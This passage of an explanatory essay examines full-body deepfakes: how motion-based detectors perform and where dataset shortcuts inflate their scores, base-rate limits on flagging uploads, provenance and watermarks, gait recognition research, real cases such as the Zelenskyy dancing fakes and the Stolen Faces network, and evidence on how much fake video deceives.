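where $p_t$ is the point's position in frame $t$. If a wrist moves along a line at constant speed, through positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, the jerk is 0. It is also 0 for steady acceleration, such as 0, 1, 4 and 9. If the wrist hesitates slightly and passes through 0, 2, 5 and 6, the jerk is −3. A one-pixel irregularity can therefore stand out even when each frame looks normal.

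The software summarises these measurements over stretches of 8, 12 and 24 frames, which gives 504 numbers per video. A small classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the video is real or fake. On GenBuster++, a collection of real and AI-generated videos, it was right 78.5 percent of the time. It correctly identified 84.2 percent of the real videos and 72.8 percent of the fakes.

GenBuster++ covers AI video in general. The method may work less well on motion transfer, where the paths come from a real body and should have realistic jerk. He et al. also measure movement only in two dimensions, without checking depth or contact, so a foot that slides smoothly along the pavement may not look suspicious.

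### Recognising the collection instead of the fake

All these scores could also be too high because researchers usually take their real clips from one or two collections and make the fakes separately. A detector can then do well by recognising where a clip came from, without learning to spot signs of generation.

A compressed video stores some frames complete and others mainly as changes from neighbouring frames. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that just counting the frames of each type, without looking at any pixels, separated real from generated clips almost perfectly in one large collection, GenVidBench. This method had an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real clip, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

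The usual precautions don't fully solve this. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected over 440,000 videos. To prevent bias, they took all the real ones from one collection and converted every video to the same compression format. Cakiroglu and colleagues could still separate the dataset's real and generated clips by frame types, with an AUC of 0.997, partly because the typical real clip had 158 frames and the typical generated clip had 33.

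Such differences can also affect detectors that are meant to measure movement. MotionPhys takes 48 frames from each clip, whatever its length. If a clip has only 33 frames, a program has to repeat some of them or fill the gap another way, which could produce strange movement in a flawless video. He and colleagues also tested MotionPhys on Ma and colleagues' collection, where its average AUC was 0.848. Part of that score might come from clip length.

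The detector ReStraV had a similar problem. Its AUC on GenVidBench fell from 0.85 to 0.60 after Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to the same format and frame rate. The same measurements separated two collections of real videos with an AUC of 0.59, so almost none of the detector's remaining performance could clearly be attributed to recognizing generated video.

False alarms matter most to people whose genuine videos are checked by a detector. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each detector to flag 5 percent of the real clips in its own training collection, then tested it on real clips from other collections. Every set of measurements they tested flagged at least 15 percent of the real clips in at least one other collection. One flagged every real clip in a collection distributed at only three frames a second. Resetting the threshold with real videos from the new collection brought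 false alarms back to about 5 percent, but reduced the share of fakes that ReStraV caught from 39 to 22 percent.

One version of WaveRep, which examines traces in the pixels, does not depend on such shortcuts. It scored 0.996 on GenVidBench and 0.981 on Ma and colleagues' collection, and about 0.97 on both after the conversion. However, its original training included two of the five generators in Ma and colleagues' collection. Cakiroglu and colleagues also fitted their own simple classifier to each detector's measurements, so the released programs might behave differently.

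The same risk exists in datasets of full-body fakes, which they didn't examine. Liu and colleagues took their real clips from TikTok and other social media platforms, which had already compressed them, while the fakes came straight from the generators. MoDA may have scored lower on internet clips partly because this difference was gone.

### A million clips

If fakes are rare, even a detector without these problems would be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploaded clips are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips. It flags 900 fakes and 99,900 real clips, so only about 0.9 percent of the clips it flags are fake.

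In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clips that are fake, $t$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the share of real clips flagged, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

The next table applies this formula to published results, again with 1,000 fakes in a million clips. It includes BusterX++, which came second to MotionPhys on GenBuster++, and a detector from *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026), which is also based on motion.

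| Detector | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDA, known generators | 98.4% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| MoDA, across generators | 84.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| BusterX++ | 57.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| MotionPhys | 72.8% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| *Latent Advection Deficit* | 90% | 26.1% | 0.3% |

The detectors were not all tested on the same clips, so we can't use the table to rank them all. MotionPhys and BusterX++ were tested on the same clips, however. MotionPhys is more accurate (78.5 against 76.6 percent), but BusterX++ would be more useful for screening uploads because it raises far fewer false alarms. For half of the flags to be right in the original example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real clip in 1,100.

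Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using MoDA to decide which clips to examine first, not to remove clips automatically. At one minute per clip, human reviewers would need 1,680 hours to check the 100,800 flagged clips. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the number of flagged clips to 10,800, of which 810 would be fake, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if, for example, both reacted to motion blur.

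The same detector's flags are much more likely to be right when there is already good reason to suspect a video. If half of the clips that reach a fact-checker are fake, 90 percent of the flags are right. The detector can therefore provide useful evidence about a disputed video, provided its error rates hold for that kind of footage, even though it is nearly useless for accusing random uploaders.

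### Models of one person's gestures

Detectors can also check whether the person in a video behaves like the person they appear to be. *Watch Those Words* (2021) describes a system that uses transcripts and facial movements to learn which expressions a person usually makes with particular words, then checks whether a new video matches that pattern. Other systems use the way a person's head and face move together.

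Checking whether a person moves in their usual way suits motion transfer well, at least in principle. If a stranger performs a speech and software copies the movement onto a president, the video shows the president's face with the stranger's habits. More realistic skin or clothing wouldn't remove this mismatch, so the method should depend less on which generator the forger used. It could also expose a human impersonator.

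But the model needs enough genuine footage to learn what is normal for that person. Collecting it is feasible for a head of state, like the subject of *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), but not for most private individuals. *Watch Those Words* also needs speech and a clearly visible face, so it wouldn't work on a silent video of a politician dancing in the distance.

A forger could also use real footage of the victim as the driving video. For example, a fake could copy the president's gestures from an old speech into a new setting, and the habits would be genuine. A mismatch doesn't prove that a video is fake either, because a real person may move unusually due to illness, injury or an unfamiliar occasion.

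### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records and watermarks are ways to check a video without looking for faults in the picture. A provenance record is a signed statement of a file's origin and edits. The camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file and signs that code with a secret key. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the code no longer matches.

A signed provenance record can help show that a video is genuine, but a missing record is only weak evidence of a fake. Most videos have no record, and a platform or a screen recording can remove one without any intent to deceive. A valid signature proves only that a certain device or program produced the file, so someone could still use a signing camera to film a fake playing on a screen.

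A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds to its own output. Because the signal is deliberate, false alarms can be extremely rare, which largely avoids the problem with the million clips. In a hypothetical scheme with a 40-bit mark, suppose each bit in an unmarked video matches by chance half of the time. Even if the detector tolerates four wrong bits to allow for compression, the chance of a false match is

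$$\frac{1 + 40 + 780 + 9{,}880 + 91{,}390}{2^{40}} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}800{,}000}$$

A million real clips would then most likely produce no false alarm at all.

However, a watermark doesn't prove that a scene is false, as with the congressman's edited photograph. Heavy editing may also damage the signal. The biggest limitation is that a watermark only helps with generators that add one. A forger who runs a downloaded model can usually turn the watermark off or choose a model that never had one.

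## Does faking the whole body deceive more than faking the face?

According to Liu and colleagues in *Stop My Dancing!*, fabricating a victim's full body and movement has "a more potent deceptive effect" than manipulating the face. Their experiments test detection software, however, and say little about how viewers react. The case for the claim rests on five premises:

1. A forger no longer needs a performer who resembles the victim.
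2. A forger can fabricate acts as well as words.
3. Viewers treat build, gait and gestures as evidence of who a person is.
4. The software is cheap and needs little skill.
5. Checks designed for faces miss the result.

All five contain some truth. But face fakes share several of these advantages, and the premise about gait partly works in their favour.

### Doing without a lookalike

In February 2021, an anonymous TikTok account posted three videos of what looked like the actor Tom Cruise, which drew over 11 million views within about a week. Kahn (2021), in *Here's who created those viral Tom Cruise deepfake videos*, says Chris Ume, a Belgian visual effects specialist, made them. Another Cruise impersonator and people on social media identified the performer as Miles Fisher, who had already played Cruise in a 2019 video, but Fisher hadn't confirmed this at the time. Ume replaced the performer's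 face and kept his hands, body and voice.

A face swap does not change the performer's build, so a much taller or broader man would have spoiled the illusion for anyone familiar with Cruise. The forgery needed both a skilled impersonator and a skilled effects artist.

In January 2026, clips based on the television series *Stranger Things* went further, replacing a performer's face, body and clothes with those of the show's actors. Someone still had to act out the movements, but that person's appearance mattered much less.

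Forgers never needed a lookalike, though, if viewers didn't know the victim's body well or didn't look at it closely. Other forgers have put politicians' faces on professional dancers, whom they presumably chose for their dancing rather than any resemblance. A lookalike can also work without any AI. Full Fact's *A compilation video of Zelenskyy dancing includes clips that aren’t of him* (2025) describes a clip that supposedly showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in a tight sparkly outfit. The man was an Argentinian dancer, Pablo Acosta, and the lower resolution of the version on social media made the difference harder to see.

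The premise is strongest for private individuals, who have no professional impersonators. A forger who wanted to fool a woman's colleagues would once have struggled to find a performer with her height, shoulders and hair, but can now take most of those features from a photograph of her.

### Fabricating acts

Changing a person's lips changes only what they seem to say. A face swap can show an act, but only one that somebody has filmed or is willing to film. To show a senator taking an envelope from a particular businessman in a particular restaurant, a forger using face swaps would have to find two performers, dress them, film the scene and swap both faces. With motion generation, the forger can make the same scene from photographs and a sentence describing it.

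Faked actions also spread more easily across languages than faked speech, because a silent clip needs no translation. DW's *Fake Zelenskyy video raises fears of AI disinfo* reports that claims about a video of Zelenskyy belly dancing also went viral in Arabic. People shared the clip to discredit him and to question Western help for Ukraine. But its maker used a face swap, so a clip doesn't need a synthetic body to have this advantage.

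Real footage can mislead in the same way. Three of the five clips in the compilation that Full Fact checked were genuine, including one from Zelenskyy's earlier career as a comic actor. Viewers who didn't know about that career could easily take these clips as evidence of how he behaves as president. In one of the genuine clips, someone had also used ordinary editing software to insert shots of Vladimir Putin laughing in the audience, taken from a video of a different show.

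Full-body synthesis therefore lets a forger show more kinds of acts, and it helps most when the scene is specific. A forger who wants to show a politician dancing embarrassingly has plenty of footage to borrow, but there is usually none for a scene in which a particular woman shoves a particular man outside a particular shop.

### Recognising people by how they move

Liu and colleagues list gait, along with the portrait and gestures, among the things a full-body generator can fabricate. A fabricated gait would make a fake more convincing if viewers use gait to recognise people and if it matches the victim's own.

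Psychologists have tested the first condition with point-light displays, which show a moving person only as dots. *Something in the way they move* (Lander and Bennetts, 2025) reviews this research. In a 1977 experiment, participants who saw a walker from a group of six friends named the right one 38 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. In another experiment, participants said whether the dots showed themselves, a friend or a stranger. They recognised themselves 69 percent of the time, and did best with expressive movements such as dancing and boxing. They recognised friends less often, but still more often than chance.

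People can recognise others by movement alone, but not reliably. In the 1977 experiment, participants were wrong more often than right, even though they knew all six candidates. *Decoding identity from motion* points out that everyone's body obeys the same laws of motion, which keeps the differences between people small. It also cites evidence that each person nevertheless has a stable, distinctive motion signature.

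Familiarity and distance both affect how much viewers rely on movement. According to Lander and Bennetts, characteristic movement mainly helps viewers recognise people they already know, although participants in one study could match strangers across different actions better than chance. *My Action, My Self* summarises research in which body motion helped most at a distance or in poor viewing conditions, while the face was the main cue close up. Gait should therefore matter most in a distant full-body shot of someone the viewer knows well, such as a colleague crossing a car park, and very little in a close view of a stranger.

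#### Whose gait does the fake show?

In motion transfer, the gait comes from the driver. Mahpod, Gaash and colleagues (2022), in *CTrGAN*, measured how much of that gait remains in the synthetic video. They applied two earlier motion transfer systems, including the dancing system by Chan and colleagues, to videos of 20 people walking. They then used three gait recognition programs, which identify people from the changing outline of the body, to identify the walker in each synthetic video.

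If the transfer had given the animated person their own gait, the programs would have named that person. They rarely did:

| System that drew the person | Named the animated person, ordinary transfer | Named the animated person, with gait correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' system | 17–29% | 19–63% |
| Video-to-video synthesis | 3.6–4.2% | 57–85% |

Random guessing among 20 people would be right 5 percent of the time, so the second system left no useful trace of the animated person's own gait. In the example Mahpod and colleagues illustrate, one program identified the driver correctly in every video.

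The last column shows the effect of their own method. It learns a person's typical postures from real footage of them walking, then converts the driver's postures to match before drawing the person. The result roughly keeps the driver's path and timing but has the animated person's gait. A forger who has such footage could therefore correct the gait too. The test was small, used low-resolution video of plain walking, and measured recognition by software. Human viewers might not notice the improvement.

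Personal style also survives in more complicated movement. Ma, Zhang and Yu (2022), in *An Identity-Preserved Framework for Human Motion Transfer*, collected videos of 101 people dancing the same choreography and found that gait recognition software could also identify people by their dancing. They object that ordinary motion transfer gives everyone the driver's posture, whereas two real people never raise an arm in exactly the same way. Their system separates an action from the personal style in which it is done, and combines the driver's action with the other person's style.

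Research on privacy confirms that the driver's identity is hard to remove. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) replaced the people in existing videos with invented people who perform the same actions. They then tried to match each altered clip to its original, comparing different moments so that a program couldn't just match a single pose. Face recognition identified the right clip 4.9 percent of the time, and gait recognition 42.6 percent. Guessing among the roughly 50 clips would be right around 2 percent of the time. Each person appeared in only one clip, so the camera angle and the type of action may have helped the gait program.

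*StablePrivacy* (2026) reports a smaller leak in a larger and harder test. Replacing the whole body cut the gait recognition rate from 24.7 to 13.0 percent with one version of the recognition program, and from 22.4 to 12.8 percent with another. Some leakage seems unavoidable as long as the new person has to copy the original person's poses.

The movement in a fake may help an investigator identify the driver. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes a way to do this for synthetic faces, using small facial movements to tell who is controlling them.

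#### Which kind of fake gets the body right?

| Technique | Build | Gait and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered lips on real footage | The victim's | The victim's |
| Face swap | The performer's | The performer's |
| Motion transfer | Mostly the victim's, sometimes with traces of the driver's | The driver's, unless someone corrects them |
| Motion generation | An estimate from the photograph | Invented by the model |

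If viewers do rely on build and gait, the most convincing technique in this table is altering the lips in real footage, because it keeps the victim's own body and gestures. Motion transfer improves on a face swap in build but not in gait. If viewers mostly ignore gait, it makes little difference whether a fake gets it right. Reliance on build and gait would therefore only partly support the claim that faking the whole body deceives more than faking the face, because full-body synthesis reproduces the victim's build and a face swap on a stranger does not.

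### Cost and skill

Ready-made services and free models now do the skilled work, and Liu and colleagues' dataset suggests that a full-body fake takes little computing. Generating the dataset took somewhat over 1,000 hours on workstation graphics cards, or about two minutes per clip. But the clips were very short, averaging around 48 frames, or two seconds of ordinary video.

This is a large change from the Cruise videos, which depended on a specialist. But face fakes have also become cheap to make, and the clearest example of mass production in late 2026 used them.

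*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, that posted political videos aimed mainly at Canadians. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays. The network grew from three active accounts posting a total of two videos a day to 157 posting 108. Its operators are unknown, but almost certainly work from outside North America.

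The method needed very little footage. One account took the first 21 seconds of a video in which Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, talked about dating. Software replaced her voice and redrew her mouth so that she seemed to talk about Canadian job losses and American tariffs. The account played the 21 seconds forwards and backwards until they filled 200 seconds. Another account made six videos, each with a different script, from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one he seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States.

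Animating Hetherington's whole body would have gained the network nothing. It needed someone who looked like an ordinary person talking to a phone, and the real footage already showed that, including the movement of her hair. Full-body software makes new kinds of fake affordable, but it doesn't replace cheap lip alteration when the deception depends only on what the person says.

### Checks built for faces

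Detectors built for face fakes lose accuracy on full-body fakes, though some face-based methods may still work when the face is large in the frame. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) looks for unnatural patterns in a person's facial measurements, and its fakes of concern include animated single photographs as well as face swaps and altered lips.

Face fakes also get past the platforms. TikTok applied its own AI label to only 4 percent of the *Stolen Faces* videos that used real creators' footage, according to Steel, and the network disclosed the use of AI in none of its videos. One reason may be that the software changed little of the footage. In the copied part of Hetherington's video, the hair and eyes closely matched the original, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.84 between pixel values, while the correlation for the mouth was 0.61. A full-body fake's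 advantage against face detectors matters less to a forger if the platforms' own checks already miss nearly all face fakes.

The larger difference is in what a fact-checker can find afterwards. When a fake uses borrowed footage, it can be compared with the original. Steel could play Hetherington's video in sync with the fake and show that everything matched except the mouth. The fact-checks of dancing politicians also relied on finding the real dancers. Motion transfer may leave a driving video to find, but motion generation leaves at most a photograph. This is a stronger version of the fifth premise because it concerns the kind of evidence that has settled public cases.

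### How the best-known dancing fakes were made

Zelenskyy's supposed belly dancing is a useful test because it shows a whole body performing an act that never took place. Full Fact's *Compilation video of Zelenskyy belly dancing includes AI deepfakes* (15 October 2026) reports that the compilation contained one genuine clip from his career as a comic actor and two AI deepfakes.

Those two are probably old face swaps in circulation again. Earlier fact-checks had traced two such fakes. In one, a dancer in a red outfit performs at an eighteenth birthday party. Full Fact first checked it in January 2024 and found video of the same dancer at an identical event, posted in February 2022. Slowed down, the fake also showed glitches in the face. In the other, DW found that someone had placed Zelenskyy's face on Acosta's body. (Blurred but otherwise unaltered clips of Acosta circulate too.)

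If the October clips are the same ones, a fake at least two years old could still spread when anyone could have generated a new dance from a photograph. The person who posts a fake can matter more than the technique. EBU Spotlight's *Donald Trump Jr. shares altered video purporting to show Volodymyr Zelenskyy* reports that an account with more than 509,000 followers posted the birthday dance with a caption calling Zelenskyy a CIA plant, and that the US president's son then reshared it.

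#### "Hundreds of millions of viewers"

*Stop My Dancing!* opens with the claim that full-body fakes have already reached hundreds of millions of viewers, but neither of the two examples Liu and colleagues give is clearly a full-body fake. If the claim were true, it would be strong evidence of a new danger.

The first is a video from July 2024 with the logo of the American broadcaster PBS, in which President Joe Biden seems to swear at his critics after leaving the election race. Alphonso (2024), in *Deepfake Video Of Biden Cursing After Dropping Out Of Race Goes Viral*, found that its maker had cloned Biden's voice and altered his lips to match. The rest of the footage, including Biden's body, came from a real speech he gave on 14 July, as Tuquero (2024) reports in *This video doesn’t show President Joe Biden’s first speech after dropping out*. One post of the video had 12.4 million views,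 according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of Joe Biden Viral as His First One*.

The second is a post by Elon Musk, cited as the source for the claim that such clips had over 100 million views. The number in the post's address dates it to 14 August 2024, the day Musk shared a video of himself and Donald Trump dancing to "Stayin' Alive", so the cited post is almost certainly the one with that video. Know Your Meme's *Donald Trump and Elon Musk's AI Dance Video* (2024) describes the video as a face swap onto two professional dancers, who had posted the original in 2021. But Sportskeeda's *Is the Elon Musk and Donald Trump dancing to Stayin Alive video* says the original dancers wore different suits. If so, the maker changed more than the faces, and the clip may be partly what Liu and colleagues had in mind.

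Even then, the figure would be weak evidence of deception. Musk's post had over 130 million views, but views include repeat visits by the same people. Musk captioned it "Haters will say this is AI", and many people immediately said it was AI. Presumably most of the audience took it as a joke.

The same clip gives a rough idea of how much a video's reach depends on the account that posts it. The X user who first posted the fake got 1.9 million views in a day, and Musk's identical copy soon had nearly 70 times as many.

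Realism can't produce differences of that size. A perfect fake would presumably convince as many viewers as genuine footage does. Going by the acceptance rates in Runway's experiment, that would increase the number of people deceived by about a third. This comparison ignores that people may share a convincing video more often, but the account and the caption can clearly make a much bigger difference.

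### Does fake video mislead more than text or audio?

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that fake video was as credible as fake audio or text. The study showed Americans invented scandals about a politician in these three formats. Up to half of the participants believed the fake videos. Partisanship affected who believed the scandals in all three formats.

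*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which more than 7,000 Americans either watched a political video or read its transcript. Those who watched the video were more likely to believe that the event had happened, but their opinions changed only slightly more than those of the readers. The videos were not deepfakes, but the results suggest that a forger would find it easier to convince people that someone did something than to change how they vote.

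Video can also help people detect a fake. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2024), Groh and colleagues asked people to tell real political speeches from invented ones. Participants did better with sound and pictures than with a transcript alone, because they relied more on how the politician spoke than on the words themselves. Better voice cloning made the task harder, so this protection weakens as the technology improves.

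These experiments are the best evidence for the opposing case, but they mostly concern people speaking, and a transcript can convey the whole content of a speech. A written description of a shove or a drunken stagger leaves the reader to imagine how bad it was, so video may have a larger advantage over text for such acts. Researchers could test this by presenting one invented act as a full-body fake, a face swap, a still picture and a written report, each to a different group, with the same caption and source.

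Such an experiment should also vary what the participants already think of the victim. Someone who already believes that Zelenskyy is a fraud may be deceived by even a crude video. A private individual's employer may have no prior opinion and no other source of information, so the quality of the video could matter much more.

### Harm that needs no belief

Some fakes do damage even when nobody believes them. The clearest case is sexual imagery made without consent, where the viewer is often the person who made it and so knows it is fake. A woman whose classmates circulate such a video is humiliated and loses control over images of her own body, whether or not they know that software made it.

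Whole-body methods matter more for fake pornography than for political lies. A pornographic face swap shows a performer's body, while newer software starts from an ordinary clothed photograph of the victim and generates an unclothed body. The forger needs no matching footage, and the result looks more like the victim. This applies to private individuals as much as to celebrities.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It counts only what its analysts find, so the true number must be higher. The best-known estimate for the start of 2026 covers still images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year. Neither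 figure separates copied movement from invented movement or measures how many viewers believed what they saw.

An EU ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission.

Labels and detectors help little against this kind of harm. A notice that a video is synthetic might protect the victim's reputation with an employer, but people can still watch the video. Preventing people from making such videos and removing the copies matter more than proving that the videos are fake.

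Ridicule works in a similar way, though usually with milder effects. A fake clip of a politician dancing in a sequinned outfit can make the politician look absurd even if nobody believes it. View counts are therefore an even poorer measure of deception, because jokes and lies can both reach millions of people.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

People who know that software can fake a body can also use that knowledge to reject genuine video. In July 2022, the US Democratic Party posted a 17-second clip of Biden talking about the attack on the Capitol. AllSides' *False claims of 'deepfake' President Biden go viral* (2022) reports that social media users claimed AI had put his face on an actor's body. The footage was real. They made this claim well before software could produce a convincing full-body fake from one photograph, so such claims evidently don't depend on good fakes.

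Genuine audio also gets called fake. When Biden phoned in to a campaign event for Kamala Harris in 2024, a viral video claimed that AI had cloned his voice. DW checked the recording with two detection services and concluded that it was genuine.

A simple calculation shows why wrongly rejecting real video may become the commoner mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and viewers perform as they did in Runway's experiment:

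| | Accepted as real | Rejected as fake |
|---|---|---|
| 900 real clips | 522 | 378 |
| 100 fake clips | 44 | 56 |

Of the 434 clips that viewers reject, 378 (87 percent) are real. People in ordinary life are less suspicious than Runway's participants, but warnings about deepfakes make them more suspicious, and most of the footage they go on to see will be genuine.

So far, politicians who lie about real evidence seem to have less success when the evidence is video than when it is text. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, in which politicians responded to real scandals by calling the reports misinformation. This won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The excuse may work better now, because false video of a whole person has become much easier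 to make since the experiments, which were run before 2023.

Full-body synthesis adds to this risk by widening the range of footage people can deny. When software could alter only faces and voices, a man filmed from behind as he broke a window could hardly claim the video was a deepfake. Now he can, without producing a fake or showing that anyone made one. This harm could grow even if forgers never used full-body software for political deception.

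### What each kind of animation makes easier

The advantage of faking the whole body lies mainly in the choice of victim and scene. For putting words in a politician's mouth, real footage with altered lips remains at least as good. The three kinds of animation extend a forger's options in different directions:

| Kind | Deceptions it makes easier | Older way to do something similar | Main difficulty for the forger |
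|---|---|---|---|
| Pose transfer | A still of a real person saluting, kneeling or embracing someone | Photo editing, or a genuine photograph with a false caption | Clothes and body parts missing from the source image may come out wrong |
| Motion transfer | A video of an exact dance, gesture or hand sign, or a live impersonation of someone's whole body | A face swap on a performer of similar build | The driver's gait may show, and someone may find the driving video |
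| Motion generation | An ordinary act that nobody filmed, such as taking an envelope or shoving a stranger, or a false continuation of real footage | Staging the scene with actors and swapping their faces | The forger has little control over the exact movement |
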